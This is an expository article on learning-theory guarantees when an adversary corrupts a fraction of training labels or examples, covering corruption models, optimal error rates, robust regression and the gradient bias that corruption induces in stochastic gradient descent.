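# Learning from adversarially corrupted labels: guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, strong convexity, corrupted features and non-convex models

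## The adversary, the training procedure and the kinds of guarantee

In machine learning theory, the problem of learning from adversarially corrupted labels is to determine what can still be proved about a model when an adversary has changed a small share of the training labels and the learner does not know which ones. The setting is supervised learning, in which a learner receives examples, each with an input x and a label y, and looks for a rule that predicts the labels of new inputs. The task is classification if the labels are categories and regression if they are real numbers.

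Two simple examples illustrate most of the ideas. In linear regression, the input is a list of d numbers, such as the floor area and age of a house, the label is the house's price, and the model predicts the weighted sum w·x. In spam filtering, the input is the number of times each of d words occurs in an email, the label is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the model predicts the sign of w·x. Learning means finding good weights w, also called parameters.

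A loss function ℓ(w; x, y) measures how badly the weights w do on one example. For regression, the usual choice is the squared loss, ½(w·x − y)². For spam filtering, the ideal loss would be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so it doesn't show which way to move the weights. Practitioners therefore use a substitute such as the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}, or the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))). The goal is a small population risk F(w), the expected loss on clean data, but the learner has only n examples and cannot compute F(w).

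Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to lower the risk from examples. The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of slopes of F at w, and it points in the direction in which F rises fastest. At step t, SGD picks one example (or a small batch), computes the gradient g_t of its loss at the current weights, and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

w_{t+1} = Π_W(w_t − α_t g_t).

Here α_t is the step size, W is the set of permitted weights, and Π_W moves any point outside W to the nearest point in W. The diameter D is the largest distance between two points of W. For the squared loss, g_t = (w_t·x − y)x, which is the current prediction error times the input.

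One email is a poor guide to all email, so g_t is noisy. On clean data it is nevertheless right on average, because its expectation is ∇F(w_t). A constant σ² bounds the noise. In the form that Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, use, the bound must hold for every w in W and every direction v of length 1:

E[(v·(∇ℓ(w; x, y) − ∇F(w)))²] ≤ σ².

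Corruption shifts the average gradient the learner uses. The gradient bias b is the distance between this average and the clean gradient ∇F(w). Unlike noise, which largely cancels over many steps, this bias keeps affecting the updates however long the learner trains. In linear regression, raising one label by δ changes that example's gradient by −δx, so the harm depends on the input x as well as on the change in the label.

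### Who changes the data, and with what powers

Most wrong labels have ordinary causes. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors, along with deliberate manipulation. Deliberate manipulation of training data is called data poisoning, in which an attacker who can contribute data, for instance through a fake user account, adds examples that spoil the model. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) attributes errors by people who rate AI outputs to simple mistakes and uncertain preferences. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that supervisors are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but which ones is unknown. An adversary is a worst case for all of these, because a theorem that holds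 wherever the adversary puts the errors also holds for careless annotators, provided they make no more errors than the theorem allows.

Even a small share of corrupted examples can raise test error substantially. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) added 1% corrupted examples to a spam dataset built from Enron emails. The baseline methods then had test errors between 13.4% and 20.5%, compared with 3% on the uncorrupted data.

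Suppose a company has 1,000 correctly marked emails and the corruption fraction ε is 1%, or ten emails. The corruption model determines what happens to those ten, and models differ in what the adversary sees and what it may change.

**Random label flips.** The mildest model has no adversary. Each mark flips independently with probability ε, below one half, whatever the email contains. With ε = 1%, about ten emails, scattered at random, end up with the wrong mark. As Diochnos explains, such noise preserves the ranking of candidate filters. A filter whose true error is e disagrees with the noisy marks at rate ε + (1 − 2ε)e, which rises with e. For example, a filter with 5% true error appears to have 5.9%.

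**Oblivious corruption.** An oblivious adversary chooses the errors without seeing the inputs or the ordinary noise in the labels. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, fix the whole list of label errors before drawing the inputs. *A Piecewise Lyapunov Analysis of Sub-quadratic SGD* (2025) makes the corresponding assumption for examples that arrive one at a time, drawing each corruption from a fixed distribution, independent of the input and the noise. In the email example, such an adversary can do almost nothing that random flipping doesn't. It picks ten positions in the file before any email arrives, and since the emails come in random order, flipping those ten marks has the same effect as flipping ten at random. The model matters more in regression, where the adversary also sets the size of each error and can add a million to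 the price of a house.

Under **agnostic noise**, the adversary knows the correct rule and the distribution that emails come from, but not which thousand the company will collect. The adversary picks a corrupted rule that differs from the correct one on at most an ε share of all email, and the learner receives ordinary emails marked by the corrupted rule. If 1% of all mail advertises one online pharmacy, the adversary can have every such message marked legitimate. The file again contains about ten errors, but all of them are pharmacy advertisements marked legitimate, and no amount of extra data from this source would reveal the mistake.

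**Label-only corruption after seeing the sample.** This adversary reads all 1,000 emails and their labels, then changes the labels of any ten but not the text. This is called nasty classification noise. Unlike agnostic noise, it can depend on the particular sample. For example, the adversary can pick the ten emails that most affect a filter trained on these data. For regression, we must also specify how far a label can move, because under the squared loss a single large enough label can shift the fit by any amount. *Deep lifts* (2026) lets the adversary see the inputs, choose up to m labels and shift each by at most a fixed amount.

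Seeing the sample turns out to be worth less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a guarantee against agnostic noise converts into one against label-only corruption, if the learner can have a polynomially larger sample. Earlier, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, had shown that if any conversion of this sort exists then a very simple one works: collect a larger pool, let the adversary corrupt it, and train on a random part of it. The adversary cannot tailor the errors to a subset that nobody has drawn yet. (That literature calls every adversary "oblivious" who corrupts the distribution instead of the sample, so agnostic noise counts as oblivious there. In regression, and in the definition above, the word means ignorance of the inputs.)

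**Malicious noise and Huber contamination.** In both models the adversary can forge whole examples, text and mark together, but cannot choose which clean examples to replace. Under malicious noise, the adversary gets the chance to replace each email with probability ε, knowing the emails so far but not the later ones. In Huber's older model, the adversary commits in advance to any distribution Q, and the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution. Either way, the file holds roughly 990 clean emails, which are a fair sample of the company's mail, and roughly ten forgeries. A forgery might repeat one word a thousand times, which the adversary could not do by changing marks alone. Blanc and colleagues show that the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in data and computing time.

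Neither forging emails nor relabelling them is always the stronger attack. Suppose ten of the thousand emails belong to a rare type of fraud. The label-only adversary marks all ten legitimate, so the learner never sees a correctly marked one. The malicious adversary gets about ten places at random, which nine times out of ten include none of the rare emails. At best, it can fill those places with copies of the rare emails marked legitimate. The learner then has about ten of these emails with each label and can hedge its prediction. The same difference appears in the optimal error rates that *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) derives for learners that may randomise their predictions, which are ε under label-only corruption and only about ε/2 under malicious noise.

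**Strong contamination.** The strongest adversary reads all 1,000 emails and replaces any ten with anything it likes. It can therefore replace the ten rare frauds with ten forgeries. This model is also called nasty noise and, confusingly, "the ε-contamination model". *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) attributes the difference from Huber's model to two powers, inspecting the sample and deleting good points. Every adversary described so far is a special case, apart from two technicalities. The first is that an oblivious adversary in regression often has a budget far larger than 1%. The second is that the budget is exactly εn in some papers and a random number with that average in others. For the emails, that means either exactly ten or, usually, between four and sixteen. The random budget is used so that an adversary who edits the sample can imitate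 one who edits the distribution.

How much the extra powers help the adversary depends on the task. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers learners that must run in polynomial time. If the learner must handle every distribution of inputs, it can learn anything under strong contamination that it can learn under malicious noise, with roughly ε extra error. If the learner may specialise to one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some classes of rules are learnable with malicious noise at some rate but not with strong contamination at a hundredth of that rate. These classes are artificial, built around a hidden key, and whether any natural class behaves this way is an open question.

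### Three kinds of guarantee

Here ŵ denotes the weights that training returns, and w* denotes the best weights in W. Theorems in this field bound one of three quantities, and it helps to check which.

The most useful guarantee bounds the excess risk, F(ŵ) − F(w*), which measures how much worse the model does on clean data than the best model of its class. Gao and colleagues split it into an error due to corruption and a statistical error that would be there anyway and shrinks as n grows. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) proves a bound of this type for an adversary who replaces up to q of the T gradients used in training, and the bound grows with q/T. In classification, a low hinge risk guarantees few mistakes, because the hinge loss is never smaller than the count of mistakes. But a small *excess* hinge risk guarantees little about the number of mistakes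 if even the best weights have a large hinge risk.

A second type of theorem bounds the distance ‖ŵ − w*‖, which matters when the weights are of interest, such as the effect of floor area on price. Against an oblivious adversary and with Gaussian inputs, d'Orsi and colleagues bound the squared distance by a constant times d/((1 − ε)²n), where ε is the fraction of labels with large errors. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss*, recover the true weights by running SGD on the absolute error |y − w·x|. Low excess risk does not guarantee that ŵ is close to w*. If the words "wire" and "transfer" always occur together, moving weight from one to the other can take ŵ far from w* without changing any prediction, so the risk stays the same.

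The weakest guarantee is an approximate stationary point, meaning weights ŵ at which the clean gradient is small, ‖∇F(ŵ)‖ ≤ γ. (At the edge of W, the requirement is that no permitted direction lowers F at a rate above γ.) This is often the only guarantee available for neural networks, and it does not imply small excess risk. For example, take a single weight w and F(w) = 3w⁴ − 16w³ + 18w² + 27. At w = 0 the gradient is zero but the risk is 27, while at w = 3 the risk is 0. SGD can get stuck near w = 0 because it is a local minimum, and the risk rises to 32 at w = 1 before falling to 0 at w = 3.

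### Convexity, strong convexity and smoothness

Whether a small gradient means a good model depends on the shape of F. The risk is *convex* if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, that is, if for all u and w in W

F(u) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(u − w).

A convex F has no local minima above its global minimum. Setting u = w* in the convexity inequality F(u) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(u − w) and rearranging gives F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ∇F(w)·(w − w*), which is at most γD when w is a γ-approximate stationary point. So for convex problems the weakest guarantee, approximate stationarity, implies the most useful one, small excess loss, with γ multiplied by D.

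The risk is *μ-strongly convex*, for some μ > 0, if it rises above each tangent at least as fast as a quadratic:

F(u) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(u − w) + (μ/2)‖u − w‖².

There is then only one best w*, and low excess risk does force ŵ to lie near it.

*Smoothness* limits the curvature from the other side. F is L-smooth if its gradient cannot change abruptly:

‖∇F(u) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ L‖u − w‖.

Smoothness matters for SGD because each step relies on the gradient at the current point, and smoothness limits how quickly the gradient changes away from that point. Requiring the loss on every example to be smooth is much more demanding than requiring only F to be smooth. Diakonikolas and colleagues need smoothness of the individual losses, whereas Gao and colleagues need it only of the population risk.

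In linear regression, μ and L are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix E[xxᵀ], which are the curvatures of F in its flattest and steepest directions. If "wire" and "transfer" always appear together, μ is zero. The spam losses are both convex, but the hinge loss has a kink, so it is not smooth. The logistic loss is smooth when the inputs are bounded, but it flattens out for large weights, so it is strongly convex only if W is bounded and the inputs vary in every direction. A common remedy is to add a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which makes any convex loss μ-strongly convex but also moves its minimum towards w = 0. Neural networks with hidden layers are in general not convex at all.

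In linear regression, the labels do not appear in E[xxᵀ] or its counterpart computed from the training set, so an adversary who changes only labels can change the linear term of the training loss but not its curvature. An adversary who can forge inputs can change both, and one large enough forged input is sufficient.

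## The error no learner can avoid

Corrupted labels cause some error that no training method can avoid. If two different ground truths can produce the same corrupted data, no algorithm can tell which one produced it, however many examples it has or how long it runs, so its output will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. The lower bounds below all rest on this argument, and they limit how much of SGD's error a different algorithm could remove.

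### Two targets, one dataset

Suppose ε is again 1% and copies of one newsletter make up 2% of a company's mail. Either of two rules could be the correct one. Rule A classifies the newsletter as spam, rule B classifies it as legitimate, and they agree on all other mail.

1. The adversary goes through the copies of the newsletter and changes the mark on each with probability one half. This alters about 1% of all marks, which is its budget.
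2. If rule A is correct, every copy started out as spam and about half are now marked legitimate. If rule B is correct, every copy started out as legitimate and about half are now marked spam.
3. Either way, each copy carries a random mark and the other emails are untouched. The corrupted data have the same distribution under both rules, so the learner behaves in the same way under both.
4. A deterministic classifier gives the newsletter one fixed answer. Under one of the two rules, that answer is wrong for all copies, which is an error of 2ε.

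A randomised classifier can toss a coin whenever the newsletter arrives. It is then wrong on half the copies under either rule, so its error is ε. If it instead answers "spam" with probability p, its errors under the two rules are 2ε(1 − p) and 2εp. These sum to 2ε, so the larger is at least ε whatever the value of p. In practice, a randomised classifier is one that outputs a probability.

Blanc credits this argument to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002. They also showed that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the rule in the class with the fewest mistakes on the training set, has an error of about 2ε given enough data. When only the labels are corrupted, this is because the correct rule disagrees with at most an ε share of the marks and the rule that ERM picks disagrees with no more than that, so the two rules differ on at most 2ε of the mail.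 ERM is therefore optimal among deterministic classifiers.

Under malicious noise, the adversary adds forged copies with the opposite label, as with the rare frauds earlier. If the newsletter makes up ε/(1 − ε) of the clean mail, genuine and forged copies each fill an ε share of the training file. A deterministic classifier can be wrong on ε/(1 − ε) of clean mail, and choosing the newsletter's label by coin toss halves the expected error.

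### The best possible error in classification

Whether randomised classifiers could reach such lower bounds in general was unclear for two decades. For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 how to reach ½·ε/(1 − ε), but only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample of reasonable size they got 6/7 of ε/(1 − ε). For strong contamination, the best known bounds were ε from below and 2ε from above. Blanc finds the optimal error in each model:

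| Corruption | Deterministic | At ε = 1% | Randomised | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 2ε | 2% | ε | 1% |
| Strong contamination, input distribution unknown | 2ε | 2% | 3ε/2 | 1.5% |
| Strong contamination, input distribution known | 2ε | 2% | ε | 1% |
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | 1.01% | ½·ε/(1 − ε) | 0.505% |

These limits apply to large samples. To come within τ of them, Blanc's learners need a number of examples proportional to d/τ² under malicious noise and strong contamination, and to about d/τ⁴ under label-only corruption. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For the spam filter sign(w·x), d equals the number of weights.

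The 3ε/2 entry is surprising because it lies strictly between the old bounds. The upper bound follows from the malicious-noise result. Blanc and colleagues found that strong contamination adds roughly ε to the error. More exactly, it raises the error from e to e(1 − ε) + ε, because the learner may be wrong on every example that the adversary removed. Substituting e = ½·ε/(1 − ε) gives 3ε/2.

For the lower bound, Blanc constructs an attack that combines relabelling with deletion. Suppose 1,000 emails contain ten copies of an invoice, nine copies of a newsletter and 981 other messages that occur once each. Suppose also that the class of rules is so rich that the learner cannot infer one message's label from another's. The adversary replaces nine of the invoices with wrongly labelled copies of the newsletter and changes the label on the tenth invoice. The learner now sees 18 newsletters, half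 with each label, and 982 messages that occur once. It can only guess the newsletter's label, which adds an average of 0.45% to its error rate, since newsletters are 0.9% of future mail. It cannot distinguish the invoice from the 981 correctly labelled messages, so it does best to trust all 982 labels. It therefore gets the invoice wrong, which adds another 1% because invoices are 1% of future mail. The total error is 1.45%, and it approaches 1.5% as the number of different messages grows.

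A learner that knows the input distribution would detect that nine invoices are missing. It could then hedge on both the invoice and the newsletter, for an average error of 0.95%. Blanc's general result for known distributions uses this principle, and it needs only a clean sample of unlabelled inputs, not a full description of the distribution. A company that can't trust its marks may therefore still benefit from a reliable archive of unmarked mail.

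**How a learner reaches ε.** The construction for label-only corruption is short enough to give here. Write the marks as y = ±1 and let h(x), between −1 and 1, be the average answer of a randomised classifier on input x. The learner looks for an h such that, for every rule c in the class,

E[c(x)(y − h(x))] ≤ 2τ,

where the expectation is over the corrupted training data. The classifier disagrees with c at rate (1 − E[c(x)h(x)])/2, and the training marks disagree with c at rate (1 − E[c(x)y])/2. So the condition means that the classifier disagrees with each rule at most τ more often than the marks do. The correct rule is one of these c, and the marks disagree with it at most an ε share of the time, which gives an error of at most ε + τ. The learner never has to find out which rule is correct. (The literature on algorithmic fairness calls this condition multiaccuracy and uses it to prevent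 systematic errors about particular groups.)

Blanc's algorithm finds h by keeping a weighted mixture of rules and classifying by a majority vote among rules drawn from that mixture. In each round it looks for the rule that violates the condition most and adds some of that rule to the mixture. About 1/τ² rounds are enough.

The majority vote is necessary. Suppose 100 messages are equally common, and each of the 100 rules in a class marks exactly one message as spam. With ε = 1%, the adversary can change the correct rule's one spam label, so that every message appears legitimate. A learner that must return one of the 100 rules, or a random choice among them, has to guess which message is spam, and its average error can be as high as 1.98%. A learner that may return a rule outside the class can call every message legitimate, and is wrong on 1%. SGD on a linear filter returns a single rule from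 the class, so the deterministic column of the table is the fairer comparison for it.

No single learner is optimal in every row. Suppose two thirds of the copies of some message are marked "spam". A learner that is optimal against malicious noise must answer "spam" at least three quarters of the time, while one that is optimal against label-only corruption must do so at most two thirds of the time. The malicious-noise learner is a reasonable compromise because it guarantees 3ε/2 in both of the other models, which is better than any deterministic classifier can guarantee.

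The gap between 2ε and ε comes from inputs like the newsletter, which have substantial probability on their own. Blanc calls them heavy points and remarks that there is little reason not to memorise their labels in practice. Without heavy points, a learner can toss the coins once for each input, fix the results, and use the resulting deterministic classifier. If no input has probability above p, this adds an error of order √p, which is negligible only if p is well below ε². For ε = 1%, no email may account for more than a small fraction of 1/10,000 of the mail. The floor of ε applies even without heavy points. If the class contains two rules that differ on 2ε of the mail, the adversary can randomise the marks on all of the mail where they differ.

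**Two definitions of error.** Many papers on agnostic noise measure a classifier's error against the corrupted rule that produced the labels instead of the correct one. By that measure, ERM already achieves about ε without randomisation. In the newsletter example, either fixed answer disagrees with half the marks, which is an error of ε, but its true error is either 0 or 2ε. A bound of ε on the error against corrupted labels therefore guarantees only 2ε against clean ones.

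Except for the learner that knows the input distribution, Blanc's algorithms are efficient if they can call an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the rule with the fewest mistakes on any given dataset. For that learner, Blanc leaves open whether an oracle would be enough. For many classes, no fast subroutine of this kind is known. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, cite two proofs that learning linear classifiers is NP-hard when any fixed fraction of the data is corrupted, so almost certainly no fast algorithm works in every case. The table gives what is possible in principle, and a practical method such as SGD on the hinge loss may do much worse.

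### The floor in regression

In regression the labels already contain ordinary noise, which the adversary can use to hide a change in the true model. Suppose all the houses in a dataset have the same floor area and age, so the task is to estimate one average price. Prices follow a Gaussian distribution around that average with standard deviation σ_noise. (The subscript distinguishes it from σ, which bounds the noise in the gradient.) Let p₀ and p₁ be the price densities under two candidate averages.

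The total variation distance TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The curve that follows the larger of p₀ and p₁ at each price has an area of 1 + TV under it. Scaling the curve by 1 − ε, the share of prices that stay clean, reduces this area to (1 − ε)(1 + TV), which is at most 1 if TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε). The adversary can then add corrupted prices to raise the clean part, (1 − ε)p₀ or (1 − ε)p₁, to the scaled curve, and distribute any remaining corrupted prices in the same way under both candidates. The two corrupted distributions are then identical.

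Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, bound the distance between two such Gaussians by the difference of their means divided by √(2π)·σ_noise. The adversary can therefore hide a difference of

√(2π)·σ_noise·ε/(1 − ε) ≈ 2.5·σ_noise·ε.

With ε = 1% and σ_noise = $40,000, the two averages are about $1,000 apart, so any estimate is at least $500 away from one of them. The excess risk under the squared loss has a floor of order σ_noise²ε².

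An adversary can cause more error when the noise has heavier tails. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) shows that if the noise is only known to have variance at most σ_noise², the lower bound on the squared error rises to order σ_noise²ε. Suppose an ε share of the prices lies σ_noise/√ε above the rest. This respects the variance bound up to a constant and raises the average by σ_noise·√ε, and an adversary can hide the increase by replacing those prices. At ε = 1%, the hidden shift is a tenth of σ_noise, compared with about a fortieth for Gaussian noise. *Robust and Tuning-Free Sparse Linear Regression via Square-Root Slope* (2022) gives a lower bound of σ_noise²ε^(2−2/r) for the cases in between, where r is larger for lighter tails and r = 2 gives σ_noise²ε. The same square root of ε appears in the lower bound for stochastic convex optimisation when only the variance of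 the gradients is bounded.

**When the inputs vary.** If houses differ and their inputs are clean, it is less obvious that the floor survives. *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems* (2019) claimed that corrupting only the labels leaves the best possible rate the same as corrupting inputs and labels together. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the proof is wrong for one natural model, in which the inputs are Gaussian and every label has the same probability ε of corruption, whatever its input. There the optimal error in the weights is of order

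σ_noise·(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where d is now the number of inputs to the regression. This tends to zero as n grows, even for constant ε. The reason is that a small change in the weights moves the predicted price of an ordinary house very little but that of an enormous house a lot. Since the adversary can hide only a shift of order σ_noise·ε at each input, the enormous houses give it away. With a single input, it is enough to discard all examples with |x| below a threshold and minimise the absolute error on the rest.

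The improvement is too slow to matter much in practice. Halving the corruption term requires the logarithm to quadruple, so if nε²/d starts at 100, it has to reach 100 million. With many inputs, the optimal estimator also has to search over all directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues give lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms as evidence that no polynomial-time method beats σ_noise·ε. Ordinary median regression, which minimises the absolute error on all the data, already achieves σ_noise·(√(d/n) + ε).

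The full error floor of σ_noise·ε returns if the adversary can choose which labels to corrupt, as label-only corruption allows. It can then corrupt the labels of the enormous houses, which had previously revealed the corruption. Practical methods can achieve vanishing error only if the adversary is oblivious.

### When half the data or more is corrupted

As ε approaches one half, the floor rises and clean examples lose their value. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, work out how fast for the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian under strong contamination. Up to constants, the optimal squared error is the larger of

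σ_noise²d/(n(1 − 2ε)) and σ_noise²ε²·log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The first expression is the usual statistical error with n(1 − 2ε) examples in place of n. Roughly, each corrupted example can cancel a genuine one, so at ε = 49% a dataset of 1,000 prices is about as informative as 20 clean ones. The second expression is the error floor due to corruption. It grows only logarithmically as ε approaches one half, and it is about eleven times larger at ε = 49% than at 25%. At ε = 1/2, two different means can generate the same data however far apart they are.

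In classification, a learner never needs to have an error much above one half, since it can toss a coin for every email. Under label-only corruption, coin tossing is the best it can do once ε reaches one half. Under strong contamination with an unknown input distribution, coin tossing becomes optimal at ε = 1/3, where 3ε/2 reaches one half.

Charikar and colleagues ask what a learner can achieve when most of the data is corrupted. If half the prices are genuine and the other half are an exact copy shifted up by $1 million, no method can identify the genuine half, but a learner can report the average of each half. In *list-decodable learning*, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. If only a fifth of the data is genuine, the adversary can plant four convincing alternatives, so the list needs at least five entries.

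A short list suffices because corrupted data either resemble the genuine data, and so cannot move the answer far, or differ enough for the algorithm to separate them into their own cluster. For a distribution whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues estimate the mean to within order σ/√(1 − ε), up to logarithmic factors, when ε is at least one half. Their method extends to minimising general convex losses, under conditions on the gradients of the genuine examples.

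The learner needs some trusted data to choose from the list. With m candidates, a number of verified examples proportional to log m is typically enough. A company that cannot rely on most of its marked emails could still use them to produce a few candidate filters, then have someone check a handful of emails carefully to pick the best.

### Sources with different corruption rates

So far ε has been a single number for the whole dataset, but labels often come from several sources, some more reliable than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, let each example i have its own known probability λᵢ of corruption. For the mean of a distribution confined to a ball of radius r, they show that the optimal squared error is, up to constants,

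r² · min over t of [1/N(t) + t²],

where N(t) is the number of examples with λᵢ ≤ t. A simple method achieves it: choose the best threshold t, discard every example with a higher corruption rate, and average the rest. The term 1/N(t) is the statistical error of that average, and t² reflects how far corrupted examples can pull it.

For example, suppose a company wants to estimate what share of its mail is spam. Its staff have labeled 1,000 emails, with 1% of the labels corrupted, and contractors have labeled 100,000, with 10% corrupted. With only the staff's labels, the bracket is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. With all the labels, it is about 0.01, nine times as large. The company should therefore discard the contractors' labels, which are 99% of its data.

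This advice depends on d, the number of parameters to learn. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, where the adversary may corrupt inputs as well as labels, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess risk with d/N(t) in place of 1/N(t). With d = 100 and the same two sources, the bracket is about 0.1 for the small clean source alone and 0.011 for both together, so the contractors' labels are now worth keeping. The corresponding lower bound is smaller by a factor of √d, here 10, so a better method than a threshold may exist. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest weighting each example according to its corruption rate, which did better than discarding examples in some of their synthetic experiments.

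Estimates of the rates that are correct to within a constant factor give the same guarantee up to constants. If every λᵢ is at least one half, robust estimation is impossible in general, but a small group of examples with λᵢ = 0 (the verified examples of Charikar and colleagues) can make it possible.

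## Plain SGD on corrupted labels, and what strong convexity adds

Plain SGD uses every label as given. It still has guarantees when some labels are wrong, because the adversary can influence training only through the gradient bias b. To get a guarantee, we need to know how large b can be and how much error a given b causes. The calculations below assume a training set so large that its average loss with correct labels equals the population risk F(w). Smaller samples add the usual statistical error.

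### Relabelling as a bias in the gradient

In a linear model, the loss depends on the weights only through the score w·x, so its gradient is a number times the input:

∇ℓ(w; x, y) = ℓ′(w·x, y) x,

where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the score. A new label changes the number but leaves x alone. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, use the same decomposition for neural networks, with the gradient of the network's output in place of x. They infer that corrupted labels are unlikely to change the gradient's direction systematically. This is too optimistic for an adversary who chooses the examples. Relabelling can only stretch, shrink or reverse the gradient of a single example, but if the adversary relabels only emails that contain the word "invoice", the changes add up and push the weight on "invoice" the same way at every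 pass.

For the logistic loss, the effect of a flipped label is very simple. Since log(1 + e^z) − log(1 + e^(−z)) = z, flipping the label y adds y(w·x) to the loss and yx to the gradient, whatever the current weights. SGD therefore minimises the corrupted objective

F̃(w) = F(w) + a·w, where a = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ over the flipped examples.

The flips add a linear term to the objective and leave its curvature unchanged, just as label changes do in linear regression. The bias b is the length of a. With the hinge loss, a flip changes the gradient by ‖x‖ or 2‖x‖ in size, depending on the score. In general, if |ℓ′| never exceeds a constant G, relabelling an example changes its gradient by at most 2G‖x‖.

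### How large the bias can be

If every input has norm at most R, then b is at most 2GRε, or Rε for the logistic loss. Other inputs need more care, because the adversary can pick the examples with the largest x. Let A be the set of relabelled examples and let 1_A equal 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. Along any direction v of length 1, the bias is at most

2G · E[|v·x| 1_A],

and b is at most the largest such value over all v. So the size of b depends on how large |v·x| can be on an ε share of the data.

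**Only the covariance is bounded.** Suppose the inputs have mean zero and variance at most s² in every direction. Then, by Cauchy–Schwarz, E[|v·x| 1_A] ≤ √(E[(v·x)²]) · √(E[1_A]) ≤ s√ε. Rare, large input values can produce a bias of this order. If a feature equals ±10 in 1% of emails and 0 in the rest, its variance is 1, and an adversary who relabels that 1% can create a bias of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 = √ε. The robust method of Diakonikolas and colleagues has a gradient error of the same order when the adversary also forges inputs.

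**Sub-Gaussian inputs.** Here the tails are at most as heavy as a Gaussian's: P(|v·x| > u) ≤ 2exp(−u²/(2s²)) in every direction. For any threshold t,

E[|v·x| 1_A] ≤ tε + ∫_t^∞ P(|v·x| > u) du.

Taking t = s√(2 log(2/ε)) makes the integral at most εs²/t, so the whole expression is of order sε√log(1/ε).

For label flips under the logistic loss, the largest possible biases are:

| Inputs | Bias b | At ε = 1% |
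|---|---|---|
| Norm at most 1 | ε | 0.01 |
| Standard Gaussian | about ε√(2 log(1/ε)) | 0.029 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |

An adversary who sees a finite sample can also exploit chance patterns in it. For sub-Gaussian inputs, this adds a term of order √(εd/n), which is at most ε when n ≥ d/ε.

Flipping a label does the most damage in a direction v on the examples with the largest y(v·x). If v is the direction of the correct rule, these are the emails that are easiest to classify. Flipping the label of an email near the boundary does little damage, because its y(v·x) is close to zero.

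All of this assumes that the adversary chooses which labels to change. If the corrupted positions are independent of the inputs, then E[|v·x| 1_A] = ε·E[|v·x|] ≤ sε, and the bias is of order ε even for heavy-tailed inputs. *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems* in effect assumes this independence, since it treats the unchanged examples as an ordinary sample. For convex losses with slope at most G, it shows that the minimiser's prediction error is at most of order r + A·G·ε, where r is the error on clean data and A is large when the risk is flat around the best predictor. As long as ε is below r/(AG), corruption does not worsen the rate. The result also covers label noise with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a mean.

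**Squared loss.** When labels can take any value, b is unbounded because ℓ′ = w·x − y is unbounded. Strong convexity doesn't change this. For example, estimating an average house price has μ = 1, yet entering one of 1,000 prices as $1 billion raises the estimate by about $1 million. Capping the labels does bound b, since b ≤ ΔRε if no label can move by more than Δ. Practitioners can also switch to a loss with bounded slope or clip the gradients.

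### What the bias costs

Let ŵ be the minimiser of the corrupted objective F̃ in W, which SGD approaches as training continues, and let r = ‖ŵ − w*‖ now stand for its distance from the best weights. A small step from ŵ towards w* cannot lower F̃, so ∇F̃(ŵ)·(w* − ŵ) ≥ 0. The clean gradient differs from ∇F̃(ŵ) by at most b, and therefore ∇F(ŵ)·(w* − ŵ) ≥ −br. Putting this into the definition of strong convexity gives

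F(ŵ) − F(w*) ≤ br − (μ/2)r².

The possible harm grows in proportion to the distance, while curvature subtracts an amount that grows with its square.

**Convex loss.** With μ = 0, the excess risk is at most br, and hence at most bD. For a finite number of steps T, suppose that SGD draws examples at random and that the expected squared length of its gradients is at most M². Expanding ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² and summing over the steps shows that the average w̄ of the iterates satisfies

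E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ D²/(2αT) + αM²/2 + bD.

With the step size α = D/(M√T), the first two terms sum to DM/√T. For b = 0.01, D = 20 and M = 1, their sum is 0.2 after 10,000 steps. The corruption term stays at 0.2, so more training can at most halve the bound.

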